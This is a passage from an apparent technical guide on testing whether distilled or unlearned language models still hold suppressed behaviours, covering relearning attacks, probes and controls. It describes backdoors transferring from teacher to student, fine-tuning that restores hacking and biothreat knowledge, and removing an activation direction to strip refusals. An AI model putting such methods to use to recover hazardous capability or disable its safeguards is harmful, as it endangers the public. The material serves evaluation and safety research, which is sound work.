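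A third option is to summarise the whole curve. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) scored models after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and averaged the area under the curve, counting every interval between scores equally. The single step from 1 to 2 therefore counts as much as the 32 steps from 32 to 64, so early recovery strongly affects the result.

To place a student between its two comparison models, the tester can use a formula that Lee and colleagues applied to distilled students:

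share of the gap closed = (student − suppressed) / (baseline − suppressed)

All three scores come from after the attack, and "suppressed" is the positive control. A result of 0 means that the student recovered as much as the suppressed model, and 1 means that it recovered no more than the baseline. Suppose the student scores 56%, the positive control 80% and the baseline 50%. Then:

(56 − 80) / (50 − 80) = −24 / −30 = 0.8

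The student's score is four-fifths of the way from the suppressed model's to the baseline's. This doesn't mean the student has lost four-fifths of the behaviour, because scores may not change in proportion to how much of the behaviour remains in the weights.

The share also has a wide margin of error. If each score comes from 200 questions and the errors are independent, the 95% interval around 0.8 runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so the student might be no different from the baseline. Asking all three models the same questions usually narrows the interval. A positive control that scores close to the baseline makes the interval much wider, because the formula then divides by a small number.

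The result also depends on how long the attack runs. If the RMU model in Chen and colleagues' figures is used as the suppressed control, the pruned model's share is 0.87 after one epoch, 0.76 after five and 0.39 after ten. Reporting only the first figure would make the pruned model look much closer to the baseline than it was after longer training.

### Why the rise from before to after misleads

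A small rise in score after the attack does not necessarily mean that little was left to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from before and after the attack for two models that had supposedly forgotten facts about hacking.

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.6 points |
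| Second | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 points |

The first model has the smaller rise, but it has more knowledge after the attack. It also seemed to have more at the start, which left it less to gain. The second model started below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. That may be noise, or the model may have learned to avoid correct answers. Either way, part of its rise was a return to the guessing level. The first model ends 18.3 points above 25% and the second ends 12.2 points above it, so measuring from 25% reverses their order.

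In the extreme case, a model that never lost the behaviour shows no rise at all. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which left its accuracy on hacking questions at 56.2%, close to the original 58.3%. After an attack it scored 53.5%, a drop of 2.7 points. That would make the noised model look more resistant than any of the unlearned models in the comparison, although it had hardly forgotten anything.

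The tester should compare the scores after the attack and report the starting scores alongside them. Dividing the rise in score by the room left for improvement gives a result that still depends on the starting score.

### Recovery that only repairs general damage

Unlearning, pruning and added noise can damage a model's general ability, and fine-tuning can restore it. The target score may then rise because the model can again read questions and choose sensible answers.

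Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that most unlearning is easy to reverse because much of the change is to representations that many facts share, which an attacker can repair using other facts. When they trained a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris, its memory that the capital of Spain is Madrid weakened 84% as much.

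Sondej and Yang then ran unlearning 50 times and applied the same attack after each run. The attack did not undo forgetting that happened before the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but later forgetting was usually reversible. They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, so it may differ for other models.

In one model tested by Chen and colleagues, general ability and forgotten facts returned together. After unlearning, its general-ability score was 0.000 and its extraction strength was 0.033. Training on retained facts alone raised these to 0.596 and 0.392. Repaired general ability cannot fully explain the return of the facts, because the baseline, which did not lack general ability, had an extraction strength of only 0.059 after the same training. The unlearned model must have kept the forgotten facts, so it counts as suppressed even though the attack worked by repairing damage.

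The repair is misleading when general ability alone can raise the score. For example, a pruned student that rises from 25% to 35% on the multiple-choice questions about biological threats has only reached the level of the filtered Deep Ignorance models.

To tell recovered general ability apart from a retained trace of the target behaviour, the tester can first repair the student by fine-tuning it on general text until its general ability stops improving, and then start the relearning test. If the target score rises during this repair but only to the baseline's level, recovered general ability is enough to explain the rise. If the score goes clearly above that level, the student has kept something more specific. A baseline that has undergone the same pruning or noise and the same distillation is a better comparison, if the developer can make one.

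Damage to a model can also hide a behaviour. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.3% on hacking questions before the attack and 25.4% after it. It also scored about 25% on general knowledge both times. The model was still guessing at everything after the attack, so the test could not show whether it had forgotten about hacking.

### Behaviours that are too easy to teach

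If the baseline learns the behaviour almost at once, the student cannot learn it much faster. The typical aeroplane pictures were useless as a test for a similar reason, since even the retrained classifier recognised them.

A model that has only suppressed a behaviour can even relearn it more slowly than a randomly initialised model learns it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules, and counted the steps needed to bring back the other half. After moderate fine-tuning, the networks relearned the rules at the three higher levels faster than a randomly initialised network learned them. But a randomly initialised network learned the lowest-level rules within very few steps, while the fine-tuned networks took longer because they first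 had to undo the suppression. A test of only the lowest-level rules would have made it seem that the fine-tuned networks had retained nothing.

At every level, relearning also took longer when the earlier fine-tuning had lasted longer. If the student had a long distillation run and the positive control had only brief unlearning, the control may relearn faster just because less training has to be undone. The tester should give the control a similar amount of further training before comparing them.

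When the baseline learns too quickly, the tester can use fewer examples, lower the learning rate and score the models after every step. Changing the target items may help more, for example by testing arbitrary dates instead of a simple answer format.

If the positive control still relearns no faster than the baseline, the test can't distinguish suppression from absence for that behaviour. For a dangerous capability, this may matter little to the release decision, because anyone able to fine-tune the student could teach it the capability as easily as restore it. It matters more for a disposition, because a suppressed one might reappear without anyone trying to restore it.

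## What relearning tests have found in distilled students

Most models in the previous section had gone through unlearning without distillation. Lee and colleagues ran a much fuller set of relearning tests on distilled students. They found that a suppressed capability came back quickly in a student that started from weights that held it, but usually much more slowly in one that started from random weights.

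They pretrained small models themselves, so they knew what each one had seen and could make a baseline that was never trained on the behaviour. They ran every small-scale experiment in two settings.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Korean text | Multiplication and division |
| Behaviour to keep | English text | Addition and subtraction |
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
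| Original model's training | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | About 100 million tokens of arithmetic and English |
| Baseline's training | The English alone | The same amount, with more English in place of the target problems |
| Score | Loss on unseen text | Accuracy on unseen problems |
| Relearning data | About 8 million tokens of Korean | About 2 million tokens of target problems and English |

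### Two students with the same outputs

In their first experiment, which they call oracle matching, Lee and colleagues used logit distillation to train two students, with the never-trained baseline as the teacher. One student started as a copy of the original model, which had the target behaviour, and the other started from random weights. In the language setting, half of the distillation text was Korean, so the students had to match the baseline's poor predictions on Korean as well as its better ones on English. The KL divergence from the teacher fell close to zero for both students.

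The team then fine-tuned the two students and the baseline on the target behaviour for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, scored the models every five steps, and kept the best score at each point. The student that started from the original model recovered the behaviour quickly. The student that started from random weights relearned it at about the same speed as the baseline. The pattern was the same at every learning rate, so it doesn't depend on choosing the best one for each model.

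This is strong evidence against relying on outputs alone. A tester who compared the students with the baseline on ordinary Korean text would have judged that both had lost the behaviour, and more questions of the same kind would hardly have helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that training can drastically change a model's outputs while leaving its underlying capabilities intact.

The experiment doesn't rule out prompts to which the students would have responded differently, because the divergence is an average and the team did not search for such prompts.

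Extra training could also explain part of the faster student's lead. Because it was pretrained before being distilled, while the other student was only distilled, it might have learned any new task faster. The next experiment makes this explanation much less likely.

### Students of suppressed teachers

A developer who already has a model that was never trained on the behaviour does not need to distil it to remove the behaviour. The practical question is whether a teacher that has only suppressed the behaviour can produce an equally good student.

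Lee and colleagues suppressed the target in the original models with MaxEnt, RMU and gradient difference (GradDiff), which trains a model to predict wanted text better and unwanted text worse. In arithmetic, MaxEnt needed only ten training steps to cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to the 1.3% mentioned earlier.

In the language setting, MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, but the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that gave the same probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would have a loss of ln(256,000), or 12.45. Judged by its outputs, the suppressed model therefore had almost no ability to predict Korean text.

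The team then used logit distillation to train a randomly initialised student from each suppressed model. Each student had its teacher's architecture and trained for as many steps as the original pretraining. The distillation text still included the Korean or the multiplication problems, but the students learned to copy their teachers' uninformative predictions instead of learning to predict the text itself.

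Without distillation, the suppressed models relearned the target quickly. Their distilled students were much slower, and some were nearly as slow as the baseline, which had never been trained on the target. In arithmetic, extra general training can't explain why the suppressed models relearned faster than the baseline, because the MaxEnt model had trained for 1,010 steps and the baseline for 1,000.

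The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the student resisted relearning better than its teacher did but less well than the students of the other methods. The RMU teacher had lost more of its addition and subtraction than the MaxEnt model, and still solved more of the target problems. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student's resistance depends on how cleanly the teacher separates what it keeps from what it suppresses.

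Accuracy may also understate what such a teacher passes on. A teacher that ranks the right answer second scores zero on that problem, but its probabilities still give the student a strong hint. Before distillation, a tester should therefore measure the probability the teacher assigns to correct answers as well as its accuracy.

The team saw a clearer failure in a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories. They suppressed a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees, then used logit distillation to train a second small model from it. This student was vulnerable to relearning, which may have been because the teacher's probabilities on other stories still contained information about trees. For example, a model that avoids writing about trees might still assign a high probability to "branch" after "the bird sat on a".

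Many real targets are probably closer to the trees case than to the Korean one. Korean has its own script, so a teacher can easily detect it and change its predictions on Korean text without affecting much else. Dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology, so a teacher trained to suppress it may still leave traces of it in many of its predictions.

### Starting from partly noised weights

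Training a student from random weights can cost as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It suppresses the behaviour in a model, damages a copy of that model, and distils the suppressed model into the damaged copy. The formula for the damage is the one given at the start:

student weights = (1 − α) × teacher weights + α × β × noise

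Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the teacher and the random draw is 0.20. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student's weight starts at 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. Distillation then continues until the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the behaviour to keep, or has made one pass through the pretraining data.

The team tested values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with five random seeds. They measured resistance to relearning with the share-of-gap formula from the previous section, and counted training steps relative to training the baseline. More damage increased resistance but took longer to repair. In the language setting, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. In arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only once α reached about 0.55.

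A tester therefore can't infer from the amount of noise that a behaviour has gone. Noise at α = 0.2 slowed the relearning of Korean, but would probably have done little to slow the relearning of multiplication.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the never-trained baseline's resistance to relearning with 60–80% of the compute used to train that baseline. Closing half of the gap took about 30%. These figures count training steps, so they leave out the compute needed to run the teacher alongside the student at every step.

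The strength of the noise, β, mattered much less than α. Even setting β = 0, which adds no noise and only shrinks all the weights by the same factor, could be effective. Lee and colleagues think the important thing is to damage the whole network and then rebuild it.

The researchers also compared UNDO with other methods after 40 and 500 steps of relearning. Two of these, RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), are meant to resist relearning. SAM does this by training a model so that small changes to its weights have little effect. The target behaviour still returned strongly in both under longer training. UNDO with α = 0.6 resisted relearning better than either of them, and better than UNDIAL, which also uses distillation but doesn't damage the weights first.

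### The test on dangerous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion parameters, using the WMDP questions on biology and hacking. They could apply much less damage to this model, because it did not recover from more. The table shows its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, after damage with β = 0 followed by distillation.

| α | MMLU |
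|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, Gemma-2-2B performed no better than guessing. Google had trained it on 2 trillion tokens, and the team could distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. In the small experiments, repairing the same damage had taken about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The team chose α = 0.25 instead.

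The team attacked these models in more ways than the small ones, using seven types of attack that varied the data mixture, question format and text length, and trying several learning rates for each. Some attacks shrank all the model's weights by 5% before fine-tuning. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to this than to the other attacks, so a tester who suspects that a student has been trained to resist fine-tuning could include it with little extra work.

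For both subjects, and with both MaxEnt and RMU teachers, the UNDO students recovered less than models that had only been through unlearning. But their MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average. Given this loss, rival methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear advantage it showed in the small experiments.

Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation and expect a developer with the original pretraining data to do better. That is plausible, given how much data the smaller models needed, but the Gemma experiment doesn't test it.

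The lower general ability may also hide some remaining knowledge, and the comparison did not include a never-trained version of Gemma. UNDO makes relearning harder, but this result can't establish that the knowledge is absent.

### How far the attacks reached

Lee and colleagues say their small-scale attacks are significantly stronger than those in contemporary work on unlearning. In arithmetic, even the never-trained baseline reached about 50% accuracy on the target problems. They argue that their figures therefore understate UNDO's resistance, though they accept that stronger attacks may exist.

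The attacks were long for models of this size, at eight million tokens for 100 million parameters. That is 0.08 tokens per parameter, nearly twice the ratio in the longest attacks on the Deep Ignorance models. The eight-million-token attacks also brought the behaviour back in the suppressed models that had not been distilled, which served as positive controls.

But the baseline's 50% also means that new learning could hide a modest head start by the end of the run, so it is better to look for one early in the curve.

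The attacks on the small models were long but varied little. The team tried different learning rates but only one data mixture in each setting, and the language attack used only Korean. A mixture of Korean and English might have recovered more from the distilled students, as mixed data did from Chen and colleagues' unlearned models.

The language baseline's shorter training, noted earlier, may have exaggerated the suppressed models' lead in relearning. It should also have helped the distilled students relearn faster than the baseline, which makes their slow relearning more convincing. The arithmetic experiment does not have this imbalance, and its results support the same conclusions.

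### From these students to ordinary ones

The students in the small experiments were as large as their teachers, but developers usually distil to get a smaller model. A smaller student may have less room for traces of a suppressed behaviour, but it may also learn everything more slowly. A tester who compared its relearning speed with that of a baseline the size of the teacher could therefore wrongly conclude that the behaviour was gone.

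The models were also weak. The original language model had a loss of 4.94 on English, which made it about as uncertain as a random choice among 140 tokens. The target made up half of its pretraining data, far more than any dangerous subject would in practice, so the students had many more chances to copy the teacher's suppressed predictions than they would with a rare target.

The targets were all broad capabilities or knowledge of a technical subject, not dispositions. Relearning was the only test for hidden ability, so a prompt or a change to the activations might still elicit it. The team also used only logit distillation, which leaves open how students trained on sampled text would behave.

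The main limitation of this result is that it depends on the student's starting weights. In practice, many students start from a pretrained checkpoint. If that checkpoint has the target behaviour, the student is more like the one that quickly relearned the behaviour in the oracle-matching experiment. In that case, the good results from randomly initialised students are no reason to expect that distillation has removed the behaviour.

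### Students that kept their teacher's weights

An experiment with models that accept images seems to conflict with the other findings. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model forget what certain people look like while still answering written questions about them. The student started as a copy of its teacher, and the team trained only the parts that process images and left the language part unchanged.

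The team used distillation in an unusual way, to protect what the student was supposed to keep. For images unrelated to the target people, the student learned to match the teacher's internal representation rather than its outputs, with a penalty equal to the squared distance between the two models' representations. The forgetting came from training against the correct answers for the target images, after the team had deleted the neurons most active on them.

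Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the student on 20% of the forgotten data. Its accuracy on the target images rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%, although it had started from weights that held the knowledge.

Deleting neurons may have removed something that ordinary fine-tuning would have left. The attack may also have been too weak, and the small rise can't be interpreted without a positive control and a never-trained baseline. Even if the student can no longer recognise these people, it was designed to keep the written facts about them, and will give those facts to a user who supplies the name.

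The Harry Potter student of Zhong and colleagues also kept its starting weights, so the oracle-matching result suggests that it would not resist fine-tuning well. In that test, Korean was still easy to recover after a full course of distillation on Korean and English text, and the Harry Potter student had far less training.

### Whether a fresh student sheds hidden dispositions

Bruce Lee, lead author on the distillation experiments, has suggested a more ambitious use of distillation, which is to train a safe student from a teacher that behaves safely whenever it is tested but has a hidden unsafe disposition. A student with random starting weights has to learn everything from the teacher's outputs. Lee conjectures that if those outputs contain only safe behaviour, the student is more likely to be as safe as the teacher appears. He supports this with the early finding that subliminal learning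 needs a shared initialisation.

Later work weakens that support, because Tang and colleagues sometimes found transfer between models with different initialisations, though it was usually much weaker.

Backdoors are a more direct challenge, because a backdoored teacher also behaves normally until a particular condition arises. De Muri and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student on clean data. The student showed the triggered behaviour in up to about 60% of its responses to triggered prompts. Mansurov and colleagues found that their smaller students also learned triggered refusals through logit distillation.

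These results don't refute the conjecture, since all the students started from pretrained checkpoints. Such a student can already refuse and only has to learn when, whereas a student with random weights would have to learn from the teacher both how and when to refuse.

Starting a student from random weights may still do little to protect it from a teacher's backdoors, because it trains on the same kind of teacher probabilities that transferred the backdoors in these experiments. The teacher and student don't seem to need closely matched weights for a backdoor to transfer, since one passed from a Llama 2 teacher to a Mistral student.

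Lee's assumption that the teacher's outputs contain only safe behaviour is therefore doubtful. A teacher's sampled text may look safe while its probabilities still reflect the hidden disposition. In Lee's experiments, the suppression training targeted the same kind of text that the students later learned from, so the teacher's probabilities on that text carried little useful information. A teacher with an undiscovered disposition has had no such training, because nobody knew what to suppress.

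The conjecture looks more plausible for sequence distillation. Students that Mansurov and colleagues trained on small sets of sampled text showed no sign of the backdoor. But Tang and Yen's results on attitudes to harm showed that sampled text isn't always safe.

To test the conjecture directly, a researcher could give a small teacher a triggered behaviour, use logit distillation to train one student from random weights and another from a clean pretrained checkpoint, and compare how often each shows the behaviour with and without the trigger. The behaviour would have to be simple enough for a small model to learn, such as switching to another language. Lee and colleagues pretrained their small models in two to three days on one to four graphics cards, so many research groups should be able to afford this experiment.

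## Looking for the behaviour in the student's internal representations

A relearning test is sometimes inconclusive, for example when the baseline learns the behaviour too quickly for a head start to show. A tester who has the student's weights can also look for traces of the behaviour in its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads text. The usual tool is a probe. Most of the results below come from models that researchers had edited, fine-tuned or put through unlearning, and only one small experiment probed a distilled student.

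### Training and scoring a linear probe

Suppose a teacher learned which of 1,400 fictional chemicals are toxic, and its student now answers "I don't know" to every question about them. The tester gives the student a sentence naming each chemical and records one layer's activations at the last token of the name. A linear probe gives each activation h a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

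A positive score means "toxic". The tester fits the probe's weights on 1,000 labelled chemicals, without changing the student, and then counts how many of the other 400 the probe classifies correctly. If half of those 400 are toxic, guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

A probe must be tested on new items, because it can memorise the ones it was trained on. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a probe trained to tell one memorised text from one paraphrase scored 100% on every model by recognising the words. The researchers therefore trained it on several such pairs and tested it on a pair left out of training.

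Testers usually fit a probe at every layer and report the best one, because they don't know in advance which layer holds the information. Picking the best layer favours lucky results, as picking the best prompt does, so testers need to run the same search on every control.

### Three controls

For the first control, the tester shuffles the training labels and fits the probe again. Accuracy on new items should then be near 50%, and repeating this a few hundred times shows how far chance alone can raise it. Chance can raise it a lot when there are few items. *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, for example, used seven pairs of texts for one model. It took the best of five layers and counted a consistently wrong probe as a right one, and under those rules at least one in 20 probes fitted to shuffled labels scored 92.9% or more.

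The second control is a randomly initialised network with the student's architecture. It has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, and a probe can use that. The researchers measured how much better a probe separated memorised texts from paraphrases than it separated two sets of paraphrases that the model had not memorised. The advantage averaged 32.3 points over the layers of a trained 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 18.8 points in a random copy, so more than half of the apparent sign of memory appeared without any training. In the trained model the advantage peaked at 64.3 points in the fourth of six layers. In the random network it was largest in the first layer and had vanished by the last, which made readings from later layers more trustworthy.

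A random network knows no language, however, so it can't show how much a probe could read from ordinary competence. That takes the third control, the same probing procedure on the never-trained baseline. In the chemicals example, the results might be:

| Model | Correct out of 400 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student, shuffled labels | 204 | 51% |
| Random network | 248 | 62% |
| Never-trained baseline | 352 | 88% |
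| Student | 360 | 90% |

The experiment gives no good reason to think that the student remembers which chemicals are toxic, even though its probe scored 90%. The baseline never learned which chemicals are toxic, so its probe must be using something else, perhaps names that resemble "cyanide" or "arsenic", and the student's probe can use the same clue. The student's probe beat the baseline's by eight chemicals, and if the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 6 points. If the baseline had scored 55%, the student's 90% would have been strong evidence.

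A baseline at 88% also leaves only 12 points for a student to show any memory. Chemicals whose names contain no clues would make a better test. This problem has occurred in practice. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, probes distinguished two sets of paraphrases with roughly 70% and 80% accuracy, even though the models had memorised neither set.

### Probing a distilled student

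*Probe-Geometry Alignment* describes a distillation experiment on a four-layer network of about 800,000 parameters that had memorised fixed endings for nine openings. The researchers trained a clean teacher from a different random start, giving it the same openings but a newly sampled ending each time, so that it had no fixed endings to memorise. They then trained the first network to imitate this teacher by logit distillation, using data that never included the memorised endings.

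The student's recall of the endings fell from about 98% to below 0.01%, while its performance on other text barely dropped. The researchers then tested whether a probe could tell the nine memorised openings from nine others, evaluating it only on openings left out of the probe's training.

| Model | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 65.6% | 73.9% | 88.3% | 100% | 100% |
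| Clean teacher | 66.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% | 58.9% | 53.3% |
| Distilled student | 65.6% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 92.2% | 91.7% |

The student behaved like its teacher, but its activations still resembled those of the network it started from. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that their oracle-matched student, which also started from weights that held the behaviour, relearned it quickly.

However, the probe detects only that an opening was once memorised, not how it ended, so the result can't establish that the student still stores the whole secret. The researchers did not run a relearning test on this student or distil a second student from random weights. Nine openings in one tiny network is also a small sample.

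Their editing experiments have a similar limitation. In a network trained to recite one secret, they edited a single attention head and cut the probability of the secret from 100% to 0.013%, but a probe still scored 100%. In the relearning test described earlier, a single training step could bring the secret back.

Both results are weaker than they sound. With one secret per network, the probe had only one memorised text to recognise, and it scored 100% for all eight secrets tested, including four that the editing had failed to suppress. In the relearning test, even the unedited network, which had never lost the secret, needed two steps, so step counts this low can't measure a head start. The version with nine secrets is more informative. In that version, a weight-editing method called MEMIT cut recall from 97.8% to below 0.01%, and the probe still scored 100% on openings it had not been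 trained on.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information. The model may make no use of it when producing the behaviour. To find out, the tester changes the activations in the probe's direction and watches the output. One way is to remove that direction:

new activations = h − (h · w)w

Here w is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. The researchers removed this direction at the fourth layer of the Pythia model. The probe's advantage at that layer fell from 64.3 to 16.1 points, but the model still recited its memorised texts, and the average probability of each token fell by at most 11%. The direction the probe used to detect memorisation was therefore largely separate from whatever produced the recitation. Later layers also rebuilt part of the signal, so a tester who removes a direction at one layer and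 sees no change should try removing it at several layers together.

Other directions do affect behaviour. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless instructions in Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned the model to remove the probe's direction from its activations on texts about hacking and biological threats. The model's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. Removing a random direction changed nothing. Removing the probe's direction also lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost nine points, but that is unlikely to explain a near-total loss of refusals.

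The tester should add the direction to the student, or set it to the value it has in a model that shows the behaviour, as in the steering experiments on password-locked models. Removing the direction would reveal little, because the behaviour is already absent from the student's output. If adding or setting the direction produces the behaviour in the student, but an equally large change doesn't produce it in the baseline, the student probably retains a usable trace of it. Adding random directions of the same size shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

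If a probe result passes its controls but fails the causal check, the information it found might still help the student relearn the behaviour, which is a reason to run a longer relearning test.

### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it may read the wrong part of the model or test for the wrong kind of pattern. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* trains a model to prevent a linear probe at the last token from detecting a memorised text. On the Pythia model, a new probe that averaged the activations over all tokens still scored 91% to 96% in the middle layers. Extending the training to these averages reduced linear probes' scores to about 55% in those layers, but the best non-linear classifier still reached 79%.

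Training can also reverse a probe's answers instead of reducing them to guesses. In the nine-secret network, a probe on the last layer of one such model scored 18.9%, where guessing would score 50%. The probe is still informative, because swapping its two answers gives 81.1%, but a tester who saw only the 18.9% might think the secret had gone. Testers can avoid this mistake by reporting the accuracy or 100% minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. The shuffled-label results need the same adjustment because it raises chance scores too. With seven test items, an uninformative probe averages 65.6% after the adjustment.

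A probe may also fail to recognise knowledge that the model acquired in a different way from the examples used to train the probe. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia until it could recite a new string almost perfectly, then applied a probe trained on texts the model had memorised in pretraining. The probe scored 50.0% at six of the seven depths and 52.1% at the other. Anyone who plants fictional facts in a teacher should therefore train the probe on other planted facts.

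The logit lens needs no training. It passes a middle layer's activations directly through the model's own output layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the words that result. If "1948" appears when the student is asked about the World Health Organization, the student may still carry the fact, which is worth testing further. But the lens can miss a fact that the middle layer carries in a form that later layers still have to translate into an output word.

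Some suppression methods would make the lens especially unreliable. Dang and colleagues also applied a method much like RMU to a 7-billion-parameter model. Afterwards, the model's activations on dangerous text had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the original model's, where 1 would mean the same direction. A lens on activations so far from their usual values would probably show unrelated words, whether or not the weights still held the knowledge. The team accepts that its method may only mask what the model knows. Fine-tuning restored many of the forgotten answers in the RMU model that Chen and colleagues tested, so failing to find knowledge with a logit lens should never count as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

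### How long representations outlast the behaviour

A long distillation run might destroy a behaviour that a shorter run would only hide. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* measured how long this takes in ordinary fine-tuning, using the networks from the section on relearning, which were trained on an artificial grammar. In this grammar, several rules can express the same hidden symbol. The fine-tuning text used only half of the rules, and the researchers tracked the other half, the deleted rules, in two ways.

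Researchers counted how often the networks still used deleted rules in the text they generated. They also trained a linear probe to read the hidden symbol from sequences that used only the kept rules, then tested it on sequences in which a deleted rule expressed the symbol. The probe could succeed on these sequences only if the network still treated the deleted rule as another way of expressing the same symbol.

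The networks soon stopped generating deleted rules almost entirely, but their representations of those rules stayed nearly intact for orders of magnitude more steps before beginning to decay.

The two processes also respond differently to the learning rate. The Adam optimiser makes each update roughly as large as the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the updates keep pushing a weight the same way, it moves a distance of about η × t in t steps. If they push it back and forth at random, it drifts only about η × √t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore:

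steady push: t ≈ distance / η

random drift: t ≈ (distance / η)²

The time the student took to stop generating the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time its representations of the behaviour took to decay was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Cutting the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00003, two of the three rates tested, should therefore make the student take about 3.3 times as long to stop generating the behaviour and the representations about 11 times as long to decay. A lower learning rate lengthens the period in which the behaviour is hidden but still represented.

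To test whether random drift was responsible, the researchers stopped penalising tokens to which the network already gave very low probability. The representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued training against the deleted rules was not the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the decay. Strong enough weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, made the representations decay sooner. A tester should therefore ask for the learning rate, weight decay and number of steps used in distillation, and measure how far the student's weights have moved from its starting checkpoint.

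Probes and relearning tests can give conflicting results during this period. Relearning began to slow while the probe's accuracy was still close to 100%, so slow relearning doesn't necessarily mean the representations are gone. However, this comparison used a single random seed.

The researchers found a similar pattern in an eight-layer model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its ability to represent French deteriorated only after that. It could recover French immediately until then, but much more slowly afterwards. In two larger code models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, this separation between output and representation appeared only in limited cases. A student that starts from a checkpoint with the behaviour and trains on text without it resembles these models. However, distillation on the teacher's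 probabilities may change representations in other ways, so the number of steps doesn't carry over.

### Carrying a direction from teacher to student

A probe is easiest to train on the teacher, because the teacher shows the behaviour openly and the tester can label its activations by what it does. How well that probe works on the student depends mainly on whether the two models started from the same weights.

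If teacher and student share an initialisation, their activations usually mean similar things, and the tester can apply the teacher's probe to the student unchanged. Blank and colleagues found that the student's steering vector comes to point in much the same direction as the teacher's, which gives some reason to expect this to work. But a steering vector describes a shift in behaviour, and a probe for a piece of knowledge may not carry over as well. The tester should first try the teacher's probe on a positive control with the same starting weights. If the probe fails there, its failure on the student is not evidence that the student has lost the behaviour.

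A student that started from different random weights than the teacher needs its own probe, even if the two share an architecture, because the 200th activation in one network need not correspond to the 200th in the other. The teacher's probe won't work at all on a narrower student, because 4,096 probe weights can't be multiplied with 2,048 activations. If the student has fewer layers, it is also unclear which of its layers correspond to which of the teacher's.

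A new probe can be trained on the student even if the student doesn't show the behaviour. In the chemicals example, the labels come from what the teacher learned. A smaller network may represent everything less clearly, so the new probe's accuracy can't be compared directly with that of the teacher's probe. It is more usefully compared with that of a probe trained on a baseline model of the student's size.

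When the student and teacher share an initialisation, it can help to run both a new probe and the teacher's probe on the student. If only the new probe beats the baseline, the student may have kept the information in a different form. If the teacher's probe also beats it, the tester can use that probe's direction in the causal check.

### Comparing the student with its starting checkpoint

A student that began from a known checkpoint offers another approach, which is to examine what training changed. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, calculated how much each neuron supports or opposes an answer:

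influence = activation × change in the answer's probability per unit of activation

A neuron with an activation of 2 that raises the answer's probability by 0.1 per unit of activation has an influence of +0.2. This influence should shrink if unlearning erased the answer. If unlearning only hid the answer, the +0.2 could remain while another neuron gained an influence of, say, −0.4.

In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, several common unlearning methods reduced accuracy on facts about celebrities to 0%. In most cases, the opposing influences grew much more than the supporting ones shrank. Retraining the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised accuracy on the others to between 18% and 68%. When the team added a penalty to one method to stop opposing influences from growing, the same retraining raised accuracy to only 15%, compared with 48% without the penalty. This supports the explanation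 that the opposing influences had been suppressing facts the model still held. The experiment had no baseline model that had never been trained on the facts, so it is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy came from guessing or new learning.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* measures change in the weights' sensitivity. For each weight, it squares the gradient of the loss on a text and averages the result over many texts. The shift is the size of the change in these values, as a percentage of their original size:

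shift = size of (before − after) / size of before × 100%

The researchers calculated it on texts about the forgotten subject, related material the model should keep, and general text. They then ran a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

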